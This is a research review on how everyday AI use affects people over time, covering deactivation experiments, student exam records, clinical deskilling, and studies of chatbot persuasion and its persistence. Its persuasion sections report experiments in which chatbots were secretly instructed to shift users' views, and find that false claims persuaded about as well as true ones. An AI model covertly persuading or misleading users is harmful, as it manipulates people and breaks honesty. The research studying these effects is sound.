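Researchers can randomly assign people who already use AI every day to stop using it, instead of assigning non-users to start. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day. They argue that such experiments will become more necessary as non-users become harder to find.

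The one-day group is the comparison group. Its members also signed up to stop and had the same software installed, so they resemble the fourteen-day group more closely than people who had never agreed to stop would.

A browser extension blocked 36 addresses belonging to AI services. It also checked each person's list of ChatGPT conversations, which revealed use of the same account on a phone. Among those who finished the study, 81% of the fourteen-day group and 92% of the one-day group followed the rules. The extension could not detect use of a different assistant on another device.

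Dropout was unexpectedly lower in the fourteen-day group, where about 86% of people completed the final survey, compared with 74% in the one-day group. A likely reason is the bonus for not using AI, which was $80 for two weeks and $5.71 for one day.

The fourteen-day group became less lonely than the one-day group, by 0.10 standard deviations, and reported seeing more people in person. Two weeks after the fourteen-day group could use AI again, it was still less lonely and also reported feeling more competent, by 0.18 standard deviations. The difference in competence had not been significant when the fourteen days ended. Nobody tested whether this general feeling of being capable was accurate, and people may simply have been proud of managing without AI.

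At the follow-up, people in the fourteen-day group also reported using AI less than people in the one-day group did. The ChatGPT records of the 326 people who shared them showed no significant difference. Studies of drift should therefore measure AI use from records when they are available.

### Using abstention to study judgment

Zhao and colleagues measured social life and well-being, but the same design could test judgment. Suppose Ana's bank has several hundred officers who have used the assistant for a year. Half of them stop using it for fourteen days, and the other half stop only on test days. On day 1 and day 14, everyone works in a supervised room and decides whether to approve each loan in a new set of old files. They estimate the probability that each decision is right and guess their total score.

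Suppose both groups score 74 on day 1. On day 14, those who kept using the assistant still score 74, and those who stopped score 78. Two weeks without the assistant has improved unassisted judgment by four points. If the officers who stopped still guess the same total, their overestimation has also fallen by four points.

The improvement could mean that they regained a lost skill or that they got used to working alone. To tell which, the bank could take the assistant away from everyone for the three days before the final test. The officers who had kept using it until then would have time to adjust their routines, but little time to rebuild a skill. If they still scored four points lower, lost skill would be the more likely explanation.

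If both groups scored 74 on day 14, the officers might never have lost anything, or might have lost something that takes longer than two weeks to recover.

A test of judgment would be less affected by participants' expectations than the surveys in the original study. People know whether they have given up AI, and those who expect to benefit may report feeling better, but that expectation is less likely to help them get more loan files right. A study as large as the original, with 20 files in each test, could reliably detect only differences of about four points or more, under the assumptions used earlier for sample sizes.

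### People who won't stop

An abstention study can only include people who agree to abstain. Zhao and colleagues screened 7,900 ChatGPT users and report that 2,895 were willing to give up AI for $40 a week. To qualify, people also had to use ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and use Chrome as their main browser. The researchers invited 1,250 people who met all the criteria, and 625 took part.

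As with the programmers who avoided METR's experiment, the people who refuse may be those whose judgment has changed most, in which case the study will underestimate drift among users as a whole. It could also overestimate drift if some people refuse because they use AI skilfully and would do much less good work without it, since their unassisted judgment may be fine.

In the original results, people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer had larger reductions in loneliness when they stopped using it, while daily time spent on it made no difference. If effects on judgment also depend on length of use, a sample with too few long-term users would give too low an estimate of those effects.

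Researchers could learn about some of the refusers by varying the payment at random. They could offer some people $40 a week and others $150. The larger offer will attract everyone who would have accepted the smaller one, plus some who would not. If judgment recovers more in the group offered $150, the reluctant users have probably drifted further, and the true average drift is likely to be higher than either group's estimate. People who would refuse any realistic sum would still be missing, and researchers would have to study them while they keep using AI.

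## Long-run records and surveys of people who already use AI

Researchers can study people who won't give up an assistant through their exam results, medical records and survey answers. These records often cover months or years, longer than most experiments. But users, schools or hospitals decided who would use AI and when, so users' results may have changed differently from non-users' even without AI.

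The largest study of this kind found that Chinese students did much worse on closed-book exams after they started using AI. The records of adults with established skills are less alarming. After AI became routine for doctors in Poland, they found fewer precancerous growths when working without it. Doctors in Norway showed no clear change, and professional Go players improved. Hardly any of these records include people's confidence, so the long-run evidence on confidence comes from surveys and is weak.

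### Students in one Chinese county

*The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) uses 30 months of records on 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12, about 90% of the secondary students in a county in central China. The local education bureau supplied exam scores, homework scores, and the times when students opened and submitted each assignment. A survey in June 2025 asked students when they had first used generative AI. Almost none had used it in September 2022, but about 80% had by the time of the survey.

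Students started in different months, which allows a staggered-adoption comparison. It has four steps:

1. Group students by the month they started using AI. Students who had not started by June 2025 are the comparison group.
2. For each starting group, find the change in average score between the month before they started and some later month.
3. Subtract the change in the comparison group's average over the same months.
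4. Average the results across all groups that had been using AI for the same length of time.

Suppose students who started in October 2024 averaged 100 in September and 81 the following March, while those who never started went from 100 to 99. The users fell by 19 points and the others by one, so the estimated effect is −18. In symbols, for students who started in month *g* and took an exam in month *t*,

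$$\text{effect}(g,t)=\mathbb{E}\left[Y_t-Y_{g-1}\mid \text{started in } g\right]-\mathbb{E}\left[Y_t-Y_{g-1}\mid \text{never started}\right]$$

Here *Y* is a student's score. Looking at changes in scores removes any fixed difference between the groups, such as one being better at maths. Subtracting the comparison group's change removes anything that affected everyone, such as a harder exam in March. The remaining difference is the effect of AI if the parallel-trends assumption holds, meaning that both groups would have changed by the same amount without AI.

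The table gives the effects as a percentage of the average score among students not using AI.

| Outcome | Effect | Time since starting AI |
|---|---|---|
| Homework score | +18% | 6–10 months |
| Time per homework assignment | −19 minutes, from 64 | 6–10 months |
| Monthly closed-book exams | −20% | 6–10 months |
| High-school entrance exam | −24% | 2 years or more |
| College entrance exam | −18% | 2 years or more |

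Scores on the monthly exams fell gradually for about six months and then levelled off. The fall was 1.4 standard deviations, which the World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital* calls extraordinarily large for education research. The figure is large partly because averaging seven to nine subjects reduces the variation between students, so the same fall covers more standard deviations. In maths alone, the fall was 0.84 standard deviations. As a percentage, the fall is close to the 17% that Bastani and colleagues found in their Turkish trial, though that drop appeared within a single session.

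### Whether AI caused the fall

Before the users started using AI, they and the non-users had similar family incomes and backgrounds, and their average exam scores differed by only about 0.2%. But the two groups might not have stayed similar even without AI. The World Bank gives the example of a student whose parents leave to work in another region. The student might turn to AI for help and also do worse at school because the parents are away. A researcher comparing the two groups would then attribute the whole drop to AI.

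Strömberg and colleagues reply that only five students who were not using AI had a fall of 20% over six months. Few students used AI in 2022 and 2023, so if family crises often caused falls that large, many non-users would have had them in those years. Such events are therefore very unlikely to explain the whole effect, though the World Bank notes that smaller ones could still explain some of it.

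The students who never started using AI could also be a poor comparison group, since by June 2025 they were an unusual minority of about one in five. The estimate stayed at −20% when the researchers expanded the comparison group to include students who had not started yet but later did. They also found no significant relationship between having many AI users in a class and the scores of classmates who didn't use AI.

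The starting dates are less certain because students reported them from memory. Teachers told students to look up when they had registered for their AI tools, but nobody knows how many did. If students had reported dates that were too late, their scores would have seemed to fall before the reported dates, which did not happen. Dates that were too early would make the effect seem to build more slowly than it did. Teachers also sent the survey, so some users may have denied using AI. Counting them as non-users would make the estimated harm too small.

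Henkel (2026), in *Does AI help with homework but harm exam performance?*, adds that the paper gives little information about the quality of the exams. Classroom teachers wrote and marked the monthly exams. However, scores also fell by about 23% on exams that used the same questions across the county, and outside experts set and marked the entrance exams.

The causal evidence is therefore fairly strong for the monthly exams. It is weaker for the entrance exams because students take each only once, so the researchers could not check whether users and non-users had been following the same trend.

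### Lost knowledge or missed learning

In the June 2025 entrance exams, only students who had used AI for at least two years showed the full penalty, and those who had used it for less time showed a smaller one. Students who had used AI for longer by then had also started earlier, so the pattern could reflect slow accumulation or differences between early and late starters. Early starters might have been more vulnerable or used worse tools. After five months of use, the penalty was about 25% for students who started in 2022 and 16% for those who started in early 2025.

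The monthly exam results make this explanation less likely. On those exams, in the same month and among the same students, the penalty reached its full size after about six months of use. If early starters were simply more vulnerable, the gap between them and later starters should have been similar on both types of exam.

Strömberg and colleagues have a better explanation. Monthly exams cover recent lessons, while entrance exams cover several years of material. A student who started using AI in January 2025 had learned most of that material by then, so AI use affected only a small part of the entrance exam.

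This suggests that students failed to learn new material but mostly kept what they already knew. If AI use had quickly eroded old knowledge, recent starters should have done badly on the older material too. The evidence is indirect, since students revise hard for these exams and may have relearned things they had forgotten.

Among students who started using AI in October 2022, the penalty on monthly exams also eventually shrank, from about 25% in early 2023 to about 16% in June 2025, even though they had been using AI for much longer by then. Students or teachers may have adapted. A straight-line forecast from the first six months would have been badly wrong.

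### Why few people noticed

A teacher could miss a 20% fall because most teachers see a student's results in only one subject. Among students not using AI, a single-subject score fell by that much in about 4% of the monthly records, so it would not have seemed remarkable. By June 2024, AI had lowered the county's average score by only an estimated 3.4%, since few students used it then. A year later, the estimate was 9.9%.

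Students could see all their own results, but their scores fell gradually while their homework marks rose. Strömberg and colleagues suggest that many did not connect the fall with AI, though they didn't ask students what they thought was happening. Their inference is plausible, since Bastani and colleagues found that students who did worse after using a chatbot did not report doing worse.

### Students who still did the work

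The losses were concentrated among students who finished their homework fastest, apparently by having AI do it. Students who didn't use AI almost always took at least 50 minutes on an assignment. Among those who had used AI for more than five months, 81% took less than 50 minutes, and half took less than 45. These faster students got high homework marks and very low exam scores.

AI users who took 50 to 65 minutes did about as well on exams as non-users who took the same time. They also got higher homework marks, which suggests they were using AI for their homework. Their exam scores before they started using AI were close to average, so they don't seem to have been unusually strong students.

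This doesn't prove that making students spend longer on homework would protect them, because those who kept working for an hour may have had stricter parents or a better idea of how to learn from AI. Also, only four students spent more than 65 minutes on homework after more than five months of AI use, according to an email from Strömberg quoted in *the 50 percent problem*, a blog post on the study.

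The reduction in homework time can't fully explain the 20% fall in exam scores either. Students saved only 2.2 to 2.8 hours a week, or 5–6% of their total study time. Homework may be especially valuable study because it makes students retrieve what they know. Students who outsourced their weekend homework may also have outsourced other work that the platform did not record.

Exam scores also fell more among students who reported using AI more. Those who reported up to an hour a week lost about 5% on monthly exams, while those who reported five hours or more lost about 30%. The loss was larger among the third of students with the highest scores before AI (24%) than among the lowest third (16%), perhaps because the stronger students had been getting more out of their homework.

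### Ten years of online maths practice

A second large record comes from ALEKS, an online maths platform used in American schools and colleges. In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) analysed 3.2 million attempts at practice problems between 2015 and 2025. They had no record of who used AI, so they compared word problems with graph problems. A student can paste a word problem into a chatbot and copy back the answer. Graph problems require the student to read and move parts of a graph on the screen, which was much harder to hand over to a chatbot during most of this period.

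After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, college students began spending less time on word problems relative to graph problems. After eleven quarters, this relative time had fallen by 27%. It fell by 31% for high-school problems and 9% for middle-school ones, but did not change detectably in grade 5, where children have less freedom to use AI.

Students might have spent less time on practice problems because they had become more efficient. To test this, the researchers compared students who took the platform's college placement test under supervision with students who took it at home. The students at home also sped up on word problems, but the supervised students did not, which is good evidence that the extra speed came from outside help.

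The evidence that students learned less is weaker. It comes from 6,698 supervised answers to questions that the placement test assigned at random. Over eleven quarters, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem, relative to a graph problem, fell by 25%, with a plausible range of 2% to 44%. A student who would otherwise have had a 60% chance of getting a word problem right would have about a 53% chance after a 25% fall in the odds.

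On unsupervised tests, the odds rose by 85%. The fall under supervision and the rise without it could have separate causes, although Rismanchian and colleagues argue that only AI use could explain both. Students copying from AI during unsupervised tests would explain the rise, whether or not their skills had changed. Weaker reading after the pandemic, for example, could have caused the fall by making word problems harder.

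The study also can't show that the students who rushed their practice were the ones who later did badly, because the practice data and the test data come from different groups of students. Four of the five authors work for the company that owns ALEKS. Even so, the contrast between the two kinds of test is a useful warning, because anyone who looked only at the unsupervised scores would have concluded that students were getting much better at word problems.

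### Colonoscopies in Poland and Norway

The records of experienced adults are smaller. The colonoscopy study described earlier, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), covered four Polish centres for the three months before and the three months after they introduced an AI system that highlights possible growths on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, gives a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5 points for the six-point fall in unassisted detection.

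Luck alone is therefore unlikely to explain the drop in detection, but a change in the doctors' working conditions might. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warns against blaming AI alone. Osmani points out that the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled after AI arrived, so a heavier workload could have lowered detection.

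Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, ran a similar test in Norway. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before AI, with AI, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers counted procedures in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. Such polyps are easier to record than adenomas because they don't need a laboratory test. Doctors with more than 1,000 previous colonoscopies counted as experienced.

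| | Poland | Norway, experienced | Norway, less experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19 | 6 | 7 |
| Detection before AI | 28.4% | 28.3% | 31.9% |
| Detection with AI | – | 26.7% | 39.5% |
| Detection without AI, afterwards | 22.4% | 27.2% | 36.3% |
| Odds ratio, afterwards against before | 0.69 | 0.93 | 1.03 |
| Plausible range | 0.53–0.89 | 0.76–1.12 | 0.79–1.34 |

An odds ratio below 1 means detection became less likely. The Norwegian study found no significant change in either group, but it doesn't contradict the Polish one. The ranges for experienced doctors overlap between 0.76 and 0.89, so both results are compatible with a modest loss of skill. If the true change were the same in both countries, a gap this large between the two estimates would occur about 7% of the time.

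The Norwegian and Polish results may also differ for two other reasons. AI did not help the experienced Norwegian doctors find more polyps, so they may never have come to rely on it. The Polish doctors were still routinely using AI on other patients when they did their later unassisted procedures, so part of their fall could be the short-term effect of working without it. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI altogether and had time to readjust.

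The less experienced Norwegian doctors' detection rate rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but the rise almost disappeared once the analysis allowed for who had done each procedure. The three doctors with the lowest detection rates did 44% of the group's procedures before AI and only 12% afterwards. The group had gained more than a year of experience between the first and last phases, so one might have expected them to improve. AI may have held back their learning, or detection may improve little at that stage of a career. These explanations can't be separated because the study had no group that never used AI.

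### Records of people who improved

Go players have had better AI than people in most professions, and have had it for longer. After the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, programs that play better than any human became widely available, and professionals began to study with them. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves by professionals from 1950 to 2021, using a strong program to compare each one with the move the program would have chosen. After superhuman programs appeared, professionals made better decisions and tried more new moves.

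This is also a before-and-after comparison, with no control group of professionals without access to AI. Because a program did the scoring, players who had memorised the openings it rates highly would score better even if they didn't understand them. Still, the players made these decisions in real games without AI, so their unassisted performance did improve.

Go professionals mostly use AI to review or prepare for games that they must play without it. They make their own decisions and then learn how good they were. Ana, the loan officer, would be in a similar position if she decided on each application before seeing the assistant's assessment.

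Riedl and Bogert (2024), in *Effects of AI Feedback on Learning, the Skill Gap, and Intellectual Diversity*, studied 52,000 players on an online chess site who could ask an AI program to analyse their games. Players asked for analysis far more often after a win than after a loss. Analysing losses improved their later play, while analysing wins made it worse. Stronger players were more likely to study their losses, so access to AI widened the gap between strong and weak players. The players chose which games to analyse, so differences in motivation could explain part of these results.

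*When AI performs, what remains?* (Riva, La Rocca and colleagues, 2026) reviews a study of 5,172 customer-support agents whose company introduced an AI assistant in stages. The assistant raised the number of problems they resolved per hour by 15% on average. When it broke down, the agents kept part of that gain, apparently because they had learned something from its suggestions, which came from a system trained on the conversations of the company's best agents. Unplanned breakdowns are a useful natural test because nobody chooses who loses the assistant, but they only show performance immediately after removal, not how long the learning lasts.

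### Surveys and a small panel

Surveys cover a wider range of work, but most record what people believe about themselves. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee and colleagues (2025) surveyed the 319 knowledge workers mentioned earlier and found that those with more confidence in AI reported less critical thinking. The workers also described a shift from solving problems to checking AI output and fitting it into their work, a finding Alam (2026) highlights in *PAUSE*, a paper on a self-assessment tool for AI users.

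Lee and colleagues asked people about their effort while using AI but didn't test them without it. Their results suggest that skills could decline through lack of practice, but can't show that they did. People can put less effort into a task without getting worse at it. Someone who uses a calculator for long division, for example, may be just as good at doing it by hand a year later. The correlation between trusting AI and thinking less could also arise because people do both on easy tasks.

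Other surveys do include a thinking test or score. Riva and colleagues describe a survey of 666 people in which frequent AI users had lower critical-thinking scores. But it tested people only once, so those who were already weaker at critical thinking may simply have used AI more.

People's reports of their own AI use are also unreliable. Rismanchian and colleagues cite a study of 70 undergraduates in which more than half of those who showed clear signs of AI use denied it. If heavy users are more likely to deny it than light users, a survey could miss a real relationship between use and skill.

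*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* describes three surveys with similar questions, run over about six months at a German institute of technology. The share of participants who used AI every day rose from 52% to 96%. The share confident that they could check difficult solutions rose at first and then fell sharply. But the surveys had only 21, 36 and 23 participants, and some people left while others joined. In the last survey, each person accounted for more than four percentage points. The researchers ran no statistical tests and had no comparison group, so the changes may only reflect differences in who took part.

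The study also gave participants four maths problems, and accuracy fell from 95% on the easiest to 48% on the hardest. This compares different problems, so it doesn't measure change over time. On the hardest problem, the share who believed their solution was right was about 35 percentage points higher than the share who were right. However, the belief figure covers only participants who had used ChatGPT, while the accuracy figure covers everyone who submitted an answer, so some of the gap could come from comparing different people.

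### Less self-confidence and more overestimation

People can lose confidence in themselves while growing more confident in the work they do with AI, so the same person can underestimate their own ability and overestimate their assisted work.

Suppose Ben, another loan officer at Ana's bank, would get 74 of 100 files right alone but believes he would get 68. With the assistant, he gets 85 right but believes he gets 93. Because he underestimates himself and overestimates his assisted work, he thinks the assistant adds 25 correct files when it adds 11.

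Several things could produce this combination. Reading polished assessments may have raised Ben's standards for his own drafts, as could happen with Ana. He also rarely finishes a file alone, so he has few recent successes from which to judge his own ability. Some of the assistant's mistakes won't be discovered until a borrower defaults. None of the studies here has followed the same workers long enough to test these explanations.

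Both of Ben's errors encourage him to delegate more, even in cases he would judge better himself. If he then loses practice, his low opinion of his own ability could become accurate. A survey that found only falling self-confidence could not distinguish Ben's pattern from modesty, or from a skilled worker noticing real limits. Researchers would need to ask Ben to estimate his scores with and without the assistant, and then test him both ways.

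### From students to experienced adults

The strongest long-run evidence of harm comes from teenagers who were still learning the material. Riva and colleagues distinguish deskilling from "never-skilling", failing to acquire a skill during training. The Chinese exam results fit never-skilling better, because the entrance-exam penalty grew as more of the material was taught after students started using AI. The results don't show that people who can already do something, such as read a balance sheet, will forget how.

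The size of the effect is even less likely to carry over. Homework is mainly for learning, so a student who hands it to AI loses most of its value. An experienced officer practises on real cases, has a reason to care about the result, and may still do much of the thinking. Her skills may also fade more slowly than facts learned last month, because she has used them for years.

Adults have to learn new skills too, though. Ana has to learn new lending rules and recognise new kinds of fraud. If the assistant handles these from the day they appear, she is much like a student who never did the homework. To check this, the bank could include some files in her delayed unassisted test that depend on knowledge she had before the assistant arrived, and others that depend on rules or frauds that appeared afterwards. If she did worse than officers without an assistant, but only on the newer files, she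 would have missed new learning. If she also did worse on the older ones, she would probably have lost skill.

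## Whether persuasion by AI lasts and adds up

Over a year of using her assistant, Ana raised her estimate of a new restaurant's chance of survival from 40% to 55%. Persuasion experiments can test parts of the explanation for a change like this, which exam results and medical records can't explain. The experiments address three separate questions: how far one conversation moves a belief, how much of that shift lasts, and whether later conversations add to it.

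One conversation with a chatbot that is trying to persuade can move political opinions by several points on a 100-point scale, and roughly a third of the shift remains a month later. There is much less evidence on repeated conversations. In the one large field experiment, eight weeks of covert persuasion had about a tenth of the effect of a single open attempt.

### One persuasive conversation

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), voters in three countries talked to a chatbot that argued for one of two leading candidates. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) gives the main results. Among more than 2,300 Americans, two months before the 2024 presidential election, a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one supporting Donald Trump moved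 likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, opposition voters moved about 10 points. Americans may have moved less because they already had firm views on two well-known candidates.

The chatbots relied heavily on facts. In Canada, the chatbot supporting Pierre Poilievre raised the share of people intending to vote for him by 7.2 points, but by only 2.5 when the researchers told it to avoid facts and evidence.

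Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, found the same thing on a larger scale. They had 76,977 people in the UK discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. Telling a model to supply facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than just telling it to be as persuasive as it could. Giving it information about the user added less than half a point on average. But the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

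People seem to be poor at noticing when a persuader's claims are false. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared chatbots with human persuaders, including champion debaters. The chatbots were more persuasive, apparently because they made so many checkable claims, about 37 per conversation. When the researchers limited a chatbot to human speed and message length, it made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had trained against it. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and the share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether people felt their partner had lied.

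### What remains after a month

Lin and colleagues contacted the American participants again more than a month later, and 84% responded. To measure persistence, they checked how well each person's immediate change predicted their change at the follow-up. By this method, 34% of the shift in candidate preference remained, or 25% if everyone who didn't respond had returned to their old view.

This method can show persistence where there is none. Suppose a voter's true preference is 50 out of 100, but she carelessly answers 45 before the conversation, then 50 right after it and 50 a month later. The method would measure a five-point shift that lasted completely, although the chatbot did not change her preference. Lin and colleagues tested their method on simulated voters, but those voters' first two answers contained no such errors.

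Comparing the randomly assigned groups avoids the problem and gives a remaining share of 26%, but the difference between the groups was no longer statistically significant. The results for voting intentions were just as uncertain. The effect on intentions to vote for Harris was almost intact at about three points, while the effect for Trump had vanished.

The other follow-ups give firmer evidence. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after one month. In a smaller test before the main experiment in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) paid 2,922 people to discuss social media with a chatbot that either praised it or gave a balanced view. Attitudes toward social media were 0.17 standard deviations more positive among people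 whose chatbot praised it. Three weeks later the difference was 0.10, or 60% of the original.

In the longest follow-up, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants from the comparison with human persuaders after five to ten months, and 2,782 rated their attitudes again. The chatbots' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with a plausible range of 0.4 to 3.3. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. In a separate experiment, a chatbot persuaded people to give more to charity but had no detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

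### Moral judgments and arguments told as stories

One small study found that the effect of persuasion did not fade. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 53 people rate how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale, such as a manager promoting a relative who does poor work. Each person discussed four acts with a chatbot that was secretly trying to change their rating, and four with a chatbot that avoided moral questions. They rated the acts again immediately afterwards, and 47 of them did so again 14 to 16 days later.

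When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.48 to 6.98, and then to 6.81 at the follow-up. When it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.19 to 4.44 and then to 4.67, though the researchers could analyse this for only 26 people. Teng and colleagues conclude that the effects grew stronger, but the later ratings did not differ significantly from the immediate ones. Ratings of the acts in the neutral conversations also fell by 0.20 over the two weeks. After subtracting that change, the shift towards leniency was the same on both dates, at 0.47 points.

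The design also makes it hard to know how much of the change in ratings came from persuasion. The chatbot argued for leniency whenever someone's first rating was above five, and for strictness whenever it was below five. Extreme ratings are partly chance, so they tend to be closer to the average the next time, an effect called regression to the mean. This would move ratings in the direction the chatbot argued, and because it would not fade over two weeks, it would look like persuasion that lasted in full. The acts in the neutral conversations are a poor comparison because their ratings started near the middle of the scale, where regression to the mean is small. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses excluded this explanation, but choosing the chatbot's direction at random would have been more convincing.

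*Durable attitude change using active processing* (Sheen, 2025), a thesis from the University of Waterloo, tested a GPT-3.5 chatbot on two controversial policies, free trade and a legal market in kidneys. The chatbot appealed to good consequences, moral duties, emotions or stories. All four approaches changed attitudes at first, and most of the changes lasted at least a week. After seven weeks, only the stories still had an effect. Yet when Sheen combined all the approaches, a change remained after eighteen weeks.

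These results are compatible if every approach had a small lasting effect that the study could detect only in the combined data. In that case, the effects of stories may not last any better than those of other arguments. People who remembered the conversation vividly had changed their attitudes more. But remembering the argument accurately made no difference, so people can apparently keep a new opinion after forgetting the reasons for it.

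### A simple model of accumulation

Suppose each week with an assistant shifts a belief by *d* points, and a fraction *r* of the earlier shift remains from one week to the next. Over many weeks, the total shift approaches *d*/(1 − *r*). If *d* is 0.5 points, the total approaches 5 points when *r* is 0.9, but only 1 point when *r* is 0.5. No one has measured *d* for an ordinary assistant, so the value of 0.5 is only an illustration.

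The follow-up studies give a rough estimate of *r*. If 60% of a shift remains after three weeks, *r* is the cube root of 0.6, or about 0.84. The table shows this calculation for each study.

| Study | Time to follow-up | Share remaining | Implied weekly *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teng and colleagues, moral judgments | 2 weeks | About 100% | 1.0 |
| Velez and colleagues, social media | 3 weeks | 60% | 0.84 |
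| Lin and colleagues, US election | Just over a month | 26–34% | 0.73–0.78 |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | 1 month | 36–42% | 0.79–0.82 |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | About 10 months | 14% | 0.96 |

The three larger studies with follow-ups of about a month or less suggest that *r* is about 0.8. A weekly shift of half a point would then level off at 2.5 points.

The ten-month result doesn't fit. If *r* stayed at 0.8, a shift of 12.9 points would shrink to less than a thousandth of a point in ten months, but 1.9 points remained. Most of a shift seems to fade within weeks, while a small part lasts much longer. Suppose a share *s* never fades and the rest shrinks to a fraction *q* each week. The total after *n* weeks is then

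$$d\left[(1-s)\,\frac{1-q^{\,n}}{1-q}+s\,n\right]$$

Setting *s* to 0.14 and *q* to 0.75 roughly matches both the one-month and the ten-month results of Hackenburg and colleagues. With *d* still at half a point, the total reaches 5.4 points after one year and 9 after two, and it never levels off. The ten-month result is uncertain, so the one-year total could be anywhere from about 3 to 8 points. The calculation also combines two studies with different models and issues, and no one knows what happens after ten months. Still, it suggests that the small part of a shift that lasts, which a one-month follow-up can't measure separately, could matter more to drift than the larger part that fades in a month.

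### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

The model assumes that weekly shifts add up. The main experiment by Velez and colleagues is the closest test of this in ordinary use. They built an assistant with common features such as web search and voice chat, and recruited registered voters from three American states to use it. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 people into groups. For the next eight weeks, 1,422 of them used a version with secret instructions to argue against each user's view on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. It was told to do this in a sentence or two whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. The others used the normal version, and at the end 632 of them had one conversation with a chatbot that argued openly against their view.

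| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Plausible range | 0.00 to 0.07 | 0.31 to 0.41 |
| Shift in support for a payment of $1,500 a month | 1 point | 21 points |

Covert persuasion had little effect, partly because it was rare. The assistant mentioned basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the covert group never saw a mention, even though the researchers paid everyone to have at least ten conversations a week and added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings.

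The covert mentions were also weak. Among people who received at least one argument because of the secret instructions, the estimated shift was only 0.07 standard deviations. The mentions had a median length of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 when the persuasion was open.

The study provides less evidence on whether the mentions added up. The effect did not grow across the weekly surveys, but they were too imprecise to show growth towards a final effect of 0.034. The third of participants whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings later received 1.9 persuasive mentions on average, compared with 0.8 in the lowest third. The top third were no more persuaded than the lowest, though this estimate was also imprecise. Velez and colleagues had planned another survey four weeks later, but cancelled it because the effect was so small.

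Their data contain a hint that the effect fades quickly. It was 0.10 among people who had an opening for the topic in the day before the final survey, and 0.06 among those who had one in the last week. These people were not a random group, so the difference may have other causes.

Even so, given the experiment's results, this kind of persuasion is unlikely to have large effects. If the effect never faded and kept growing at the same average rate, it would take about 85 weeks to match the effect of the single open conversation.

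### Four weekly conversations on one topic

In *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026) analysed 770 people from Talk2AI, an Italian project. Each person had four conversations, a week apart, with one of four models, always on the same topic (climate change, health misinformation or anxiety about maths). Each conversation had ten exchanges.

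After every conversation, people rated from 0 to 100 how convinced they were of their initial arguments. In what Carrillo and colleagues call inertia, most stayed near where they had started, and those who began highly convinced rarely became much less so.

The inertia is real, but it doesn't show that the conversations had no effect. The first rating came after the first conversation, so the study couldn't detect any change during that conversation. The study had no group without AI, and its results cover only people who completed all four sessions. The website also encouraged users to challenge the model by offering ready-made replies, such as asking whether it was sure. This probably made people harder to persuade than they would be with an assistant they simply trusted.

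People who trusted AI more reported larger changes of opinion, which is the basis for the title's claim that AI persuades only susceptible people. But Wolfe and Williams found that people misremember their earlier beliefs, so these reports are weak evidence. People who trust AI may also be more willing to credit it with changing their minds.

### Suggestions that arrive while people write

A writing assistant can influence people without holding a conversation. In *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2024) had 2,582 people write about social issues with an assistant that suggested sentence continuations favouring one side. In a survey afterwards, people's attitudes had moved towards that side, and most did not realise that the suggestions were biased. The topics included the death penalty, standardised tests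 and whether people with criminal convictions should vote, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

Warning people about the bias may not protect them. Teng and colleagues, discussing the published version of this research, note that attitudes shifted despite an explicit warning. One possible reason is that the suggestions become part of the writer's own text. *The AI Memory Gap* found that people often misremember which ideas came from an AI. Writers may therefore later treat a suggested argument as their own.

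These experiments measured attitudes after the writing task, so they can't provide a value for *r*. But autocomplete avoids the main obstacle that Velez and colleagues met, which was finding a natural way to raise a topic, because the user is already writing about it. Someone who writes about the same issue every day could see hundreds of slanted suggestions in a year.

### Resistance, opposing influences and repetition

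The simple model treats *d* and *r* as fixed, but both could change as people use an assistant.

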